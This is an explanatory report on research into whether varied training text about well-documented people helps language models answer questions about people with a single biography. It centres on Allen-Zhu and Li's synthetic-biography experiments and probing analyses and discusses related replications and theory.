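# Whether training data about famous people helps language models answer questions about little-documented people

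## How a model learns facts about people, and what "minority" means here

Language models are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Most of what they can say about the world comes from the text their developers train them on, which covers people very unevenly. Presidents, film stars and footballers appear in it many times, in different wordings, while most of the other people it mentions appear only once or twice. Does the text about famous people help a model answer questions about someone with a single short biography, even when no more text about that person is added?

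In a controlled experiment in *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on biographies of invented people. Adding a second set of people, each with several differently worded biographies, raised accuracy on questions about the people with only one biography from 4.4% to 86.8%. This improvement seems odd given how models learn and recall facts about people.

### Tokens, pretraining and fine-tuning

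Before text reaches a model, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare facts, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out that tokenizers give common English words a single token each but break rare names into long strings of fragments. A name like "Anya Briar Forger" may therefore reach the model in several pieces, which it has to treat together as one person. Tokenizers can treat even socially similar names differently, according to *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026).

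Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the procedure reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. Each term is close to zero when the model gave the right token a probability near 1, and large when it gave that token a probability near 0. The sum treats facts like any other text, so the name of a birthplace is one more token to predict, just like "the" or "in". A person with one biography of about 73 tokens, the average in the experiment, adds only about 73 terms each time training passes over the data.

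Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is much shorter. Here the model trains on questions together with their answers, so that it learns to follow a question with a short reply. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned on questions about some people and tested on questions about others. If a model had already trained on a test question, a correct answer would show only that it had memorized that answer.

Researchers often write a fact as three parts: a subject, a relation and an answer. For example, the birth date of the invented Anya Briar Forger is written as (Anya Briar Forger, birth date, October 2, 1996). This scheme is a simplification. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took the facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* from real Wikipedia pages and found that many involve several relations at once. One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Three parts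 are enough for birthdays, universities and employers, though. The fact stays the same however it is worded, but pretraining text always presents it in a particular wording.

### Storage and extraction

Anya's biography in the training text has six sentences, and the first gives her birth date. After pretraining, a researcher can type "Anya Briar Forger was born on" and the model will continue with "October 2, 1996". The model has stored the fact, meaning that it can reproduce it in the context where it appeared in training. The researcher then fine-tunes the model on questions about other people and asks, "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" The model gives a wrong date. It has failed at extraction, which means using a stored fact to answer a question worded differently from the training text.

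When each person in the experiment had one biography and every biography kept the same sentence order, models continued the biographies almost perfectly but got most questions about the test people wrong. They got the first token of each fact right more than 99% of the time when continuing a biography. Birth dates were a partial exception, with about a third of the answers right, probably because the date always came straight after the name. Allen-Zhu and Li also showed a larger model the same biographies 1,350 times, and it still could not answer the questions. For this reason, "well-documented" has to mean that the training text describes a person many times and in varied wording, not just that it mentions them often.

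When researchers use invented people, they know what a model has trained on. The training text of commercial models is mostly secret, so researchers need a test that relies only on the model's responses. Calderon and colleagues built one, using the words "encoding" for storage and "recall" for extraction. They test storage with two tasks. In one, the model continues a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the answer, and in the other it answers a direct question placed after the same passage. The model responds eight times to each task. The fact counts as encoded if, on either task, more than half of the responses that a grader can mark are correct. To test knowledge, they ask four questions without the passage, two for the answer and two in reverse (such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). The model must get more than half right on each of the four questions.

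The standard for storage is deliberately looser than the standard for knowledge. One correct answer is enough to show that a model stores a fact, but a model that knows the fact should answer correctly however the question is phrased. Part of the gap between a model's storage score and its knowledge score therefore comes from the scoring rule, because a model that reliably answers three of the four questions counts as not knowing the fact.

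The title of their paper compares the two kinds of failure to an empty shelf and a lost key. When a model gives a wrong answer about Anya, the shelf is empty if the fact never got into the weights, and the key is lost if the fact is there but the question doesn't retrieve it. Ordinary accuracy counts both as wrong answers, but they need different remedies. More text about Anya might supply a missing fact, while a failure to retrieve one may only need a different kind of training.

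### How unevenly the text covers people

English Wikipedia is often included in training data, and its coverage is easy to measure. It had around 7 million articles in December 2025 (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026, *Wikipedia at 25*). Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteer editors, put the number of biographies at 2,135,812 in June 2026. That is tiny compared with the number of people alive today, so anyone with an article is unusually well covered.

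Even among subjects that Wikipedia mentions, coverage is lopsided. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, turned English Wikipedia into a training corpus and counted the hyperlinks to each entity (a person, place, organization or other distinct thing). About 4.3 million entities had at least one link. Of these, roughly three quarters had ten or fewer, with 993,000 having exactly one and another 2.2 million having between two and ten. Only 13,000, or 0.3%, had more than a thousand. These figures cover every kind of entity, so coverage of people alone may be more or less lopsided. Wikipedia's style guide also calls for linking only the first mention in an article, so the link count is closer to the number of articles that mention an entity than to its total number of mentions.

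Linguists call this shape a Zipf distribution, in which a few names are extremely common and the great majority are rare. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found this pattern for countries in a much larger training corpus, where China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. For people, the counts can fall sharply after the most common name. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports a search for about 48,000 well-known living people in a large set of web images and captions. Donald Trump's name came up more than twice as often as anyone else's.

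The people at the top also come from a narrow set of occupations. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examined the 995 people whose English Wikipedia articles had the most views between October 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 382 were from film and television, 229 from sports, 147 from music and 123 from politics. The other 114 were from all remaining fields, including science, business, law and literature.

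### Page views and document counts

To study the effect of coverage, researchers would ideally know how often each person appeared in a model's training text. When that text is public, they can count the documents or passages that contain the person's name. Most developers do not publish it, so researchers use substitute measures, most commonly the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page.

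Page views measure how often readers look people up, not how much has been written about them. Seets and colleagues left Cleopatra out of their ranking because Google's voice assistant had used her name in an example query, which inflated her page views. Views can also surge after a model's training text ends. The article on the activist Charlie Kirk had 5.2 million views in total before September 10, 2025, the day he was killed, and nearly 15 million on that day alone. Training text that ends in 2024 reflects none of that later attention.

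In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested how well page views stand in for mentions in training data. They drew 5,000 people at random from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and counted each person's names in 7.4 trillion tokens of training text from the OLMo models, whose developers publish all of it. For the 200 people with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest, they compared the counts with page views up to the end of 2024. The rank correlation was 0.82 across all 400 people but 0.003 among the 200 with the fewest mentions. A correlation of 1 means that both measures put people in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

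So page views separate the famous from the obscure quite well, but they are almost no help in telling which of two obscure people a model has had more text about. The 0.82 probably overstates somewhat how well page views work, since the comparison leaves out everybody in the middle and the two extremes are easy to tell apart. The other figure may be near zero because people with very few mentions differ little from one another, so small accidents can change their order. Either way, when studies rank little-documented people by page views, the order is largely noise.

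Counting names also has problems. Gottesman and colleagues note that a search for the football team "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call it "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds passages about the city. For people, a name count misses pronouns. Anya's biography names her once and then uses "she" for five sentences, so the count records one mention for six facts. A high count doesn't guarantee that a particular fact appears, since a politician's name may appear in ten thousand news reports that never give a birthday. A count also cannot distinguish ten copies of one paragraph from ten independent descriptions, and the 1,350 passes over unchanged biographies suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

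### Two meanings of "minority"

Allen-Zhu and Li call their well-documented people "celebrities" and the people with one biography each the "minority group". The minority group differed from the celebrities in how much text there was about each member and how varied that text was. Both groups had 100,000 members. The minority group did not share a gender, an ethnicity or a nationality. The program that generated the people drew their names and pronouns at random.

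In everyday use, a minority is a social group that is underrepresented or disadvantaged because of, for example, gender, ethnicity or nationality. Its members may be well documented or little documented. Kamala Harris, a woman of Black and South Asian descent, belongs to social minorities in American politics, but she is clearly well documented. Her article drew 15.4 million views in August 2020, more than any other on English Wikipedia that month. A white male accountant from Ohio whose only trace in the training text is a four-line retirement notice in a local paper would belong to no social minority in the United States. He would still be the sort of person the experiment's "minority group" stands for, because he is little documented.

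The two senses overlap in practice, since only about a fifth of English Wikipedia's biographies are about women. Research on rare facts often treats them as one. Badhe and colleagues report that the field has no single agreed definition of "long-tail knowledge", the usual name for information that appears rarely. Research on language processing tends to define it by frequency, while research on fairness tends to define it by who is missing from the record. Their survey deliberately includes both. Combining the two would be a mistake here, because a change in training could raise accuracy for every little-documented person without changing the gap between men and women.

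### Why help from other people is surprising

A model that can state the birthday of every celebrity in the experiment still cannot infer Anya's from them. The generating program picked each birth date independently, with equal chances, from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, which makes 67,200 possible dates. The probability that Anya's date is October 2, 1996 is 1 in 67,200 whether or not one has seen the other people's birthdays. The same goes for her birth city (one of 200), her university (one of 300), her major (one of 100) and her employer (one of 263).

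Only the sixth fact about Anya, the city where she works, can be partly inferred from biographies of celebrities. The program always used the city of the employer's headquarters, so these biographies can teach a model that people at Meta Platforms work in Menlo Park. This would help with Anya's work city if the model could already extract her employer. But it affects only one question out of six, so it cannot account for a rise from 4.4% to 86.8%.

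Anya's own biography is in the training text with or without the celebrities, and it is the only source for the other five facts. So adding the celebrities must change what the model does with text it already had. Perhaps training on them leads the model to store everyone's facts in a form it can retrieve when asked a question, or perhaps it makes the model better at retrieving the facts it has stored. In both cases, the added data helps by changing how the model handles facts about everyone, not through the content of any biography.

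Facts about real people are not independent of their names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) argues that models can infer a person's likely ethnicity from a name, because training text often puts full names next to ethnic, religious and national labels. A model could use the same associations to guess that someone with a typically Icelandic name was born in Iceland, without having stored any facts about that person. Calderon and colleagues tried to screen out facts that a model could guess from context. Without such screening, an accuracy score counts a lucky guess the same as an extracted fact, and a model that relies on these guesses will be wrong about people whose lives do not fit the usual pattern for their name.

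## The experiment that added well-documented people to the training data

Allen-Zhu and Li completed the experiment in September 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Most of their paper is about why models fail to answer questions about text they have memorized. The result on well-documented people came from studying that problem and is hard to judge without knowing how the same models perform when nobody in the training text is well documented.

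### Invented people and small models

The main dataset, bioS, has 100,000 invented people. A program gave each person a first name from a list of 400, a middle name from another list of 400 and a last name from a list of 1,000, and discarded duplicate full names. After drawing a person's six facts, it wrote one sentence for each, choosing from about 50 templates per fact. For birth dates, one template uses "was born on" and another, used for Carlos Jameson Stokes, uses "has his annual celebration on".

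A second dataset, bioR, is meant to be closer to real text. Allen-Zhu and Li used Llama, a language model from Meta, to turn the facts into biographies of about 50 words. Llama varied the order of the facts and made up details. For instance, it added that Nicole Kevin Pratt, a management graduate who works for Procter & Gamble, was promoted in 2019 and had a husband and three children. The researchers discarded biographies that left out any of the six facts.

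The models follow the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, but use a newer method for tracking each token's position. The researchers used a model with 124 million weights for bioS and one with 302 million for bioR, because Llama's prose in bioR is harder to predict than the templates in bioS. Both models started from random weights, so all their information about language and people came from this training. Each training sequence was 512 tokens long, enough for about seven biographies of randomly chosen people.

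After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on six questions about each person in one half of the group and tested it on the other half. Answers had to match exactly, so "Princeton" would be wrong for "Princeton, NJ". A model that always gave the most common answer to each question would get about 2.7% right on average. Nearly all of that would come from the work city question, because 13.7% of the employers have their headquarters in New York.

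### Accuracy without the second group

With one biography per person and the sentences always in the same order, accuracy on the test people was 9.7%. Correct answers about birth dates account for more than half of this, and accuracy on the other five questions averaged about 5%.

The model learned nearly all the answers it was fine-tuned on, but it failed on questions about everyone else. Fine-tuning may have overwritten what it had learned from the biographies, so the researchers tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them. Accuracy on the test people rose only slightly. A model with 682 million weights, or almost 7,000 for every person in the dataset, also failed, so a lack of room in the model doesn't explain the problem either.

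Varying the text did help, even though it added no facts about anyone. Accuracy was 41% when each person had five biographies with different wording but the sentences in the same order. It was 70% when each person had one set of six sentences shuffled into five different orders, and 96.6% when the five biographies differed in both wording and order. Order apparently matters more than wording here, perhaps because a fixed order lets the model use the earlier facts in a biography as cues for the next one, and a question about Anya's employer provides none of those cues.

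Shuffling only once, so that each person had a single biography in its own random order, lowered accuracy from 9.7% to 4.4%, probably because the birth date no longer came right after the name in most biographies. The main comparison starts from this 4.4%, which is not much better than always guessing the most common answer.

### Adding the well-documented people

For the main test, Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 invented people to the pretraining text, none sharing a full name with anyone in the original group. Each added person has five biographies, which differ in wording and sentence order. The original people, including Anya, keep their one shuffled biography. The researchers pretrained a model on both groups together, fine-tuned it on questions about the well-documented added people only, and then asked it about the little-documented original people.

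With well-documented people added to the training data, the model's accuracy on the little-documented people was 86.8%, or about five of the six questions for each person. Without them, the model gave about one correct answer for every four people. The result was similar with the Llama-written biographies, where accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

| Biographies of the people tested | Added people | Accuracy |
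|---|---|---|
| Templates, one each, fixed order | None | 9.7% |
| Templates, one each, shuffled | None | 4.4% |
| Templates, five wordings, fixed order | None | 41% |
| Templates, one wording in five orders | None | 70% |
| Templates, five wordings, shuffled | None | 96.6% |
| Templates, one each, shuffled | 100,000 with five each | 86.8% |
| Llama-written, one each | None | 10.0% |
| Llama-written, one each | 100,000 with five each | 76.3% |
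| Llama-written, one each, full name throughout | 100,000 with five each, full name throughout | 82.2% |

Training on five varied biographies of each little-documented person would raise accuracy on questions about them from 4.4% to 96.6%. Adding biographies of well-documented people instead achieves about nine tenths of that improvement. It also works better than training on five versions of each little-documented person's biography that differ only in sentence order.

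The two runs differ in their fine-tuning questions as well as their pretraining text. Without the added group, the questions had to be about little-documented people, because the data included no one else. With the added group, they were about well-documented people, and those questions might teach the task better. To check, the researchers took the model pretrained on both groups, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the little-documented people and tested it on the other half. They found "negligible differences", so the improvement comes from the pretraining text, and the choice of people for the fine-tuning questions has little effect.

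### What happens with other kinds of added text

The researchers tested whether any extra English text would help as much as the added people did. A model that has read only biographies has a narrow command of English, and improving it might help the model understand questions. Using the Llama-written biographies, they replaced the added people with WikiBook, a 16-gigabyte collection of English Wikipedia and books. Half of the training sequences came from WikiBook and half from the biographies. The model's English improved, but it still did badly on questions about the people in the biographies.

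The WikiBook control also weakens the explanation that the gain came from repeating the little-documented people less often. Adding any text reduces that repetition, which could conceivably make the model memorize less rigidly, but WikiBook also took up half of the training and didn't produce a comparable gain.

Adding well-documented people still raised accuracy on the little-documented people when the two groups' biographies had different formats, but by less than when the formats matched. In one variant, the sentences were in the fixed order for little-documented people and in random order for well-documented people. In another, biographies of little-documented people repeated the full name in every sentence, while those of well-documented people used it once and then switched to pronouns. When both groups had Llama-written biographies with full names throughout, accuracy on the little-documented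 people reached 82.2%.

Little-documented people whose biographies gave their full name next to every fact benefited less from the added group than those whose biographies named them once. This is the more surprising of the two mismatches, because repeating the name would seem to help: the model no longer has to work out who "she" is. What the model learns from the well-documented people seems to be partly tied to the form of their biographies, and it carries over less well to text in a different form. This happens even though the mismatches are small, since both groups still had six short sentences about the same six facts.

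The larger number of people is unlikely to explain the improvement by itself. Accuracy was only 4.4% when the training text already included 100,000 people described once each. The added people differed in having several varied descriptions each. The experiment doesn't show how many such people a model needs, because the added group always had 100,000 members. The effect would be much more useful if it required one well-documented person for every hundred little-documented people rather than one for each.

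### How often the model read each biography

The little-documented people had one biography each, but the model read that biography many times. On bioS, pretraining without the added group took 80,000 steps, and each step covered 96 sequences of 512 tokens. That comes to

80,000 × 96 × 512 ≈ 3.93 billion tokens.

At 73 tokens per biography, this is about 53.9 million readings. Divided among 100,000 biographies, it makes about 540 readings of each.

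The number for the run with both groups is less clear. The little-documented people have 100,000 biographies in total and the well-documented people have 500,000. If the program picks biographies at random, five out of every six will be about well-documented people. However, Allen-Zhu and Li write in their appendix that text about the well-documented people appears "with a 1/6 chance". They present this as a consequence of the number of biographies per person, so they probably meant the little-documented people. They may also have deliberately shown the model fewer biographies of well-documented people than the counts imply.

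The two readings imply very different training. The paper gives no separate step count for this run, so this report assumes it was also 80,000.

| Share of training text about well-documented people | Readings per little-documented person | Readings per well-documented person |
|---|---|---|
| None (original run) | 540 | – |
| 5/6, from the number of biographies | 90 | 450 |
| 1/6, as the appendix has it | 450 | 90 |

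If well-documented people made up five sixths of the training data, the model trained on Anya's biography only a sixth as often as before and still became far better at answering questions about her, which would make the result even more striking than it first appears. If they made up one sixth, the model trained on her biography five sixths as often as before, and a small share of added text had a large effect. The second case would matter more to someone who wants to know how much added text is enough.

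Either way, extra readings of Anya's biography can't explain the improvement. Under the five-sixths share, the run would have needed 480,000 steps for her biography to be read as many times as before. Even if the run was that long, repetition alone had already failed in the runs with 1,350 passes.

### From invented people to real ones

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the improvement with Llama-written biographies "strongly suggests" the same thing happens in the real world. The effect doesn't depend on both groups sharing a stock of sentence templates, since it is nearly as large with Llama's freer wording. But the data differ from the web in more than sentence style. For example, one of the Llama-written biographies describes an insurance agent born in 2098.

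The two groups are alike by design in most other respects. Their names, cities, universities and employers come from the same kind of list. All the text is in English. Everyone has exactly six facts, and the biographies contain all six. This design isolates the effect of varied descriptions well, but it also removes most of the obstacles found in real text.

With 400 first names and 1,000 last names, each first name belongs to about 250 of the well-documented people and each last name to about 100. Anya's full name is new, but every part of it appears in the biographies of well-documented people. Each of the 200 birth cities is also the birthplace of about 500 of them, so to answer a question about where Anya was born, the model has to connect her name to a city it has already learned to give as an answer many times. A real little-documented person may have an unusual surname, come from a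 village that no famous person comes from and work for a company with nine employees. The experiment doesn't test whether the added group would help with such a person.

Each person in the experiment also has a unique full name, whereas a real accountant may share a name with a footballer. And since the two groups don't differ by gender or nationality, the experiment can't show whether text about well-documented men helps models answer questions about little-documented women, or whether text about well-documented Americans helps with questions about little-documented Nigerians.

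Repetition is probably the biggest difference. Even on the less generous reading, the model went through each little-documented person's biography about 90 times, which was plenty for it to store the facts. Developers of large models usually avoid this much repetition. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, point to several model families trained with only one or two passes over the data. Such a model may never store anything from a single mention of a retired accountant. The well-documented people in the experiment made stored facts easier to extract, but there is no reason to think they could supply a fact the model failed to store.

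The WikiBook control also poses a problem for the real-world claim. English Wikipedia has many biographies of famous people, so in a sense the researchers did add real celebrities to the training text, and it didn't help much. But those biographies were only part of WikiBook, and they look nothing like a 50-word summary of someone's education and employer. A small model may also not have learned much about the people in them. The control therefore suggests that including real celebrities somewhere in the training text is not enough, though it doesn't show that they are useless.

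Some evidence on the other side comes from models already trained on a large part of the web. Wu and colleagues taught such models invented facts, with a meaningless token in place of the relation. To teach a model that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross, they trained it on "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They used 100 facts for each of five relations and trained on each fact 20 times. After this training, a model with 1.5 billion weights got 36% of ordinary questions right. They then fine-tuned it briefly on 50 facts per relation, using a single wording of the question, and it reached 76% on facts it had not seen in question form. The other seven models they tried, with up to 14 billion weights, also improved substantially.

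So models with ordinary pretraining can extract facts that they learned by rote in one fixed format, which the small models trained from scratch mostly could not do. This would be expected if the varied text in ordinary pretraining had the same effect as the added people. However, Wu and colleagues did not compare models with and without text about famous people, so any other part of the pretraining could be responsible. Their format was also easy. The answer came almost directly after the name, with no other facts in between, much like the birth date in the fixed-order biographies, which was the one fact the small models could often extract. Wu and colleagues' models also had only a few hundred facts to learn.

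It is plausible that text about famous people helps real-world models answer questions about little-documented people, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. Varied descriptions of some people help a model extract facts about others when it has stored those facts and the descriptions of the two groups look alike. It is also hard to say what the broader claim implies for an existing model, since practically every large model has already trained on text about celebrities. If that text helps, current models' performance on questions about obscure people already includes the benefit.

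### Attempts to repeat the result

Several other groups have rebuilt the biographies, which was necessary at least at first because, according to *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), the original dataset was not public. That paper uses its own version to study whether models can name the source of a fact. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) follows the original setup, with 200,000 people, biographies for pretraining and questions for fine-tuning, to study how models lose old abilities during new training. Neither paper tests the effect of an added group.

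Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, came closer to testing this while studying how to remove facts from models. They invented 10,000 people and gave about a sixth of them ten biographies each, written from different templates, and the rest one each. They trained GPT-2 models with 20 million to 210 million weights on all the biographies, along with questions about half of the people. The models sooner learned to answer questions about the people with ten biographies, but by the end of training, accuracy was around 80% for both groups.

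People with a single biography did almost as well as those with ten, but this doesn't confirm that the frequently described group helped them. Krishnan and colleagues didn't train a model without that group, because their study didn't call for it, so there is nothing to compare the 80% with. They also mixed the questions into the main training instead of saving them for fine-tuning. With the same mixing, Allen-Zhu and Li got more than 85% with one biography per person and no well-documented people. Krishnan and colleagues also scored answers more leniently, giving partial credit for those that shared some words with the correct one.

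The closest independent follow-up, *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), varied how much more often some people appeared than others and tracked what the models learned about the whole population. It tested the models on new wordings of the biographies, without fine-tuning them on questions. None of these four studies compared question accuracy for a fixed set of little-documented people with and without a well-documented group, so the original experiment is still the only direct evidence for the jump from 4.4% to 86.8%.

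## What changes inside the model: facts become attached to the name

To find out why the added people help, Allen-Zhu and Li examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token as it reads. If the activations at Anya's name already contain her employer, the model could use them to answer a question that gives only her name.

### Two ways of looking for a fact

The researchers used two kinds of probe. For the position probe, they fed a biography to the pretrained model and stopped just before each of the six facts. In Anya's biography, the first stop is right after "was born on" and the next is just before "Princeton, NJ". At each stop, they trained a linear classifier on the 768 activations of the model's last layer to predict the facts still to come. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest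 sum.

The researchers freeze the model's own weights and train only the classifier and a small adjustment to the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into numbers before the model processes it. The adjustment has about 100,000 trainable numbers, compared with the model's 124 million weights, and doubling its size made little difference.

If the classifier can predict Anya's employer when the text has only reached "was born on", the model must have connected the employer to her name, because the text so far contains nothing else about her. If the classifier succeeds only several sentences later, the model may also depend on those sentences.

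In the query probe, the model receives only a full name between a start marker and an end marker, and the classifier works from the activations at the end marker. The embedding adjustment is larger here, at about 800,000 numbers, because a bare name is an unusual input for a model trained only on biographies. A high score means that the classifier can identify the fact from the model's activations when the name is the only information given.

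The same position probe succeeds on some pretrained models and fails on others, so the difference must come from the models' frozen weights, even though a classifier could in principle learn the facts during its own training.

### Where the facts appear

With one fixed-order biography per person, the position probe predicted the first token of the employer's name 99.5% of the time at the position just before the name, but only about 1% to 2% of the time at earlier positions tested. Always guessing the most common first token would score 1.5%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe scored 99.9% on the employer at the first position tested and at least 99.8% on every other fact.

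When the five biographies differed in wording but kept the same sentence order, the probe at the first stop scored 42% on a person's major and 5.5% on the employer, which comes later in the biography. The model answered 43.5% of questions about majors correctly and 10.2% of questions about employers. The probe scores therefore track question accuracy across facts within one model as well as across training sets.

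The query probe's scores also rose and fell with question accuracy across the training sets. This is not very surprising, since both tests start from a name and adjust a small number of weights to get a fact out, so whatever makes one easy will probably make the other easy. Still, the query probe shows that, in the successful models, a simple linear readout can find the fact before the model has seen any question.

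### Anya's employer and the faulty chain

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the models trained on one fixed-order biography per person rely on "flawed logic". Anya's birth date comes directly after her name, so the model has to get it from the name. For later facts, it can also use the facts that come before them. There are about 13.4 million possible combinations of birth date and birth city for 100,000 people, so fewer than one person in a hundred shares both with someone else. Together, "October 2, 1996" and "Princeton, NJ" identify Anya almost as well as her name does.

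The model can then learn that someone with this birth date and birth city studied at MIT, and that someone with this birth date and university works at Meta Platforms. It predicts every fact in the biography correctly, so training has almost no error left to reduce. But a question about Anya's employer mentions neither her birth date nor her university. The model would have to get her birth date from her name, then her university, then her employer, without writing down any of the steps.

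Models like these are bad at recalling a fact without first stating what came before it in training. In their companion paper on knowledge manipulation, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned models to give two facts in one answer. According to their slides, accuracy was 98% when the model had to name the employer and then the work city, but 5% when it had to give the city first. This happens when the biographies always put the employer before the city, which leads the model to connect the city to the employer and not to the person. Similarly, the slides report that a model that gave full birth dates with 100% accuracy got only 20% of birth years right when asked for the year alone.

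The position probe shows the same dependence in fixed-order biographies. Its score for the work city was 13% just before the major, 69% just before the employer and 100% just before the city. The model apparently begins to compute the city just before it names the employer.

A model that reads text in both directions also had this problem. Allen-Zhu and Li trained one to fill in hidden words, for almost twice as many steps as the ordinary model. It did well on questions about birth dates and majors but badly on most others. When "Bellevue" is hidden, the "WA" next to it is a better clue than the person's name, so the model learns to connect the two parts of the answer. The name is the best clue to a birth date, because months, days and years don't help predict one another, and to the many majors that are a single word.

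### How far the chain explains the failure

The work city depends on the employer, so using one to predict the other is sensible. It would be more surprising if the model linked independent facts, such as birth date and birth city. To test for this, Allen-Zhu and Li wrote biographies in three pairs of sentences: birth date then birth city, university then major, and employer then work city. They shuffled the order of the pairs but kept each pair together. The probe predicted the second fact in a pair much better once the first had appeared. Writing five versions of each person's biography weakened this pattern but didn't remove it.

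The test cannot establish that the model uses the birth date to recall the birth city, because the city always comes straight after the date. A model that recalls each fact only when it is about to state it would show the same jump without using the date.

The scores for single shuffled biographies help to separate these explanations. Suppose the model knows only the fact it is about to state. After k of the six facts have appeared, a fact that is still to come is next with probability 1/(6 − k). If g is the score from always guessing the most common answer, the probe should score

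1/(6 − k) + (1 − 1/(6 − k)) × g.

For the work city, suppose that the model can also infer the answer whenever the employer has already appeared. If the city isn't next, the employer has appeared with probability k/5, so the expected score is

1/(6 − k) + (1 − 1/(6 − k)) × (k/5 + (1 − k/5) × g).

With g at 2.5% for birth cities and 14.8% for work cities, both formulas come close to the measured scores.

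| Facts already stated | Birth city, expected | Birth city, measured | Work city, expected | Work city, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.9% | 28.5% | 61.7% | 62.2% |
| 3 | 35.0% | 36.8% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| 4 | 51.3% | 53.3% | 91.5% | 92.2% |

So the model does link the employer to the work city. But even after the model has read four other facts about Anya, the probe can barely predict her birth city until the point where the city comes next. At that point the model could be using her name, the earlier facts or the exact wording of the sentence, and the probe can't show which. One test would be to change the birth date in Anya's biography and see whether the model still continues with Princeton.

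There is better evidence for the broader claim that these models can't recall most of the facts from the name alone and need something else from the biography. That may be a chain of facts or a memorized string of words, but a question doesn't provide either.

### What the added people change

The table above describes the little-documented people in the main comparison before anyone was added to the training text. At the first stop in their biographies, the probe scored 19.2% on the birth city, close to the 18.8% that the formula predicts for a model that knows only the next fact. The name alone therefore gave the probe almost no information about where the person was born.

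Allen-Zhu and Li added the well-documented people to the training data and repeated both probes on the little-documented group. Facts about this group were now often readable at earlier positions and more directly from the full name. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that this explains the high question accuracy. Training on the well-documented people had therefore changed where the model stored facts about the little-documented group.

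The likely reason is that the same weights handle both groups. A well-documented person has five biographies, each with the facts in a different order. The employer may follow the birth date in one and come first in another, so the model can't rely on the preceding fact to predict the employer. Only the name comes before the employer in all five, so training pushes the model towards a general method of looking up facts from names. The model can then fit Anya's biography by adding her facts to the same lookup, which may take a smaller change to the weights than memorizing her biography as a separate sequence.

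Mixing questions into pretraining also gave high accuracy without any well-documented people, which offers some independent support for this account. The training text included questions about half of the people, and a question gives the model only a name to work from. The model first learned the answers for that half. Its predictions in the other half's biographies caught up later, and it began to answer questions about those people only after that. As with multiple biographies, training text that required the model to get from name to fact for some people helped with others who had no such text. Several biographies per person are therefore only one way to create that requirement.

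The probes also suggest a simpler reason why the added group helped less when the little-documented people's biographies repeated the full name in every sentence: models had less room to improve on questions about these people. Without any added people, models already answered between 31% and 38% of questions about their university, major, employer and work city correctly, according to Allen-Zhu and Li. Accuracy therefore could not rise by 82 points, as it did in the main comparison. The mismatch in format may still matter, but the smaller gain is weaker evidence for that than it first appears.

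These results don't prove that accuracy rises because facts move to the name. Adding people to the training data changes both the probe scores and the accuracy, so some other effect of that training could explain the higher accuracy. Researchers could get stronger evidence by replacing the activations at Anya's name with those from another person's name and checking whether the answers change to match that person.

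### Proofs about very small models

Mathematical work on simplified models can show which conditions are enough for extraction. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) includes a proof that even a transformer (the standard design for language models) with only one layer can memorize every fact in its pretraining data. It is harder to explain why fine-tuning on some facts makes others available.

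*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) studies a model trained on sentences that each contain filler, a subject, a relation phrase such as "was born in" or "hails from", and an answer. Frequent facts appear with K different relation phrases and rare facts with only one. During pretraining, the model learns to rely on the relation phrase to produce the answer. A question contains the subject and a marker for the question format but no relation phrase, so at first the model lacks the cue it learned to use.

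Fine-tuning on frequent facts teaches the model to treat the question format as a substitute for the phrases that appeared with those facts in pretraining. If the fine-tuning facts cover enough phrases, the model can also answer questions about facts that it saw only in pretraining. Covering enough phrases is easier when each fact appeared with more of them (a larger K). Suppose there are 50 phrases and fine-tuning uses 50 facts. If each fact appeared with one randomly chosen phrase, the chance that none of them covers a particular phrase is (1 − 1/50)⁵⁰, or about 36%. With five phrases per fact, it is (1 − 5/50)⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the model is much more likely to be able to access a rare fact stored under that phrase.

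Frequently described subjects can provably help with rare ones in this way, and Xu and Chen found the predicted trends in experiments with GPT-2 and a Llama model with about one billion weights. But this doesn't explain the main result with invented people. In the runs without an added group, the models failed despite ample coverage of each phrasing. With about 50 templates per fact and questions about 50,000 people, fine-tuning included each one about 1,000 times, even when each person had only one biography.

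The biographies were difficult because the model could rely on earlier facts about the same person. The sentences in the proof also lack this difficulty, since each contains only one fact. The theory therefore covers failures caused by unfamiliar wording, while the probes suggest that the model never linked some facts to the name. Real training text could cause both kinds of failure.

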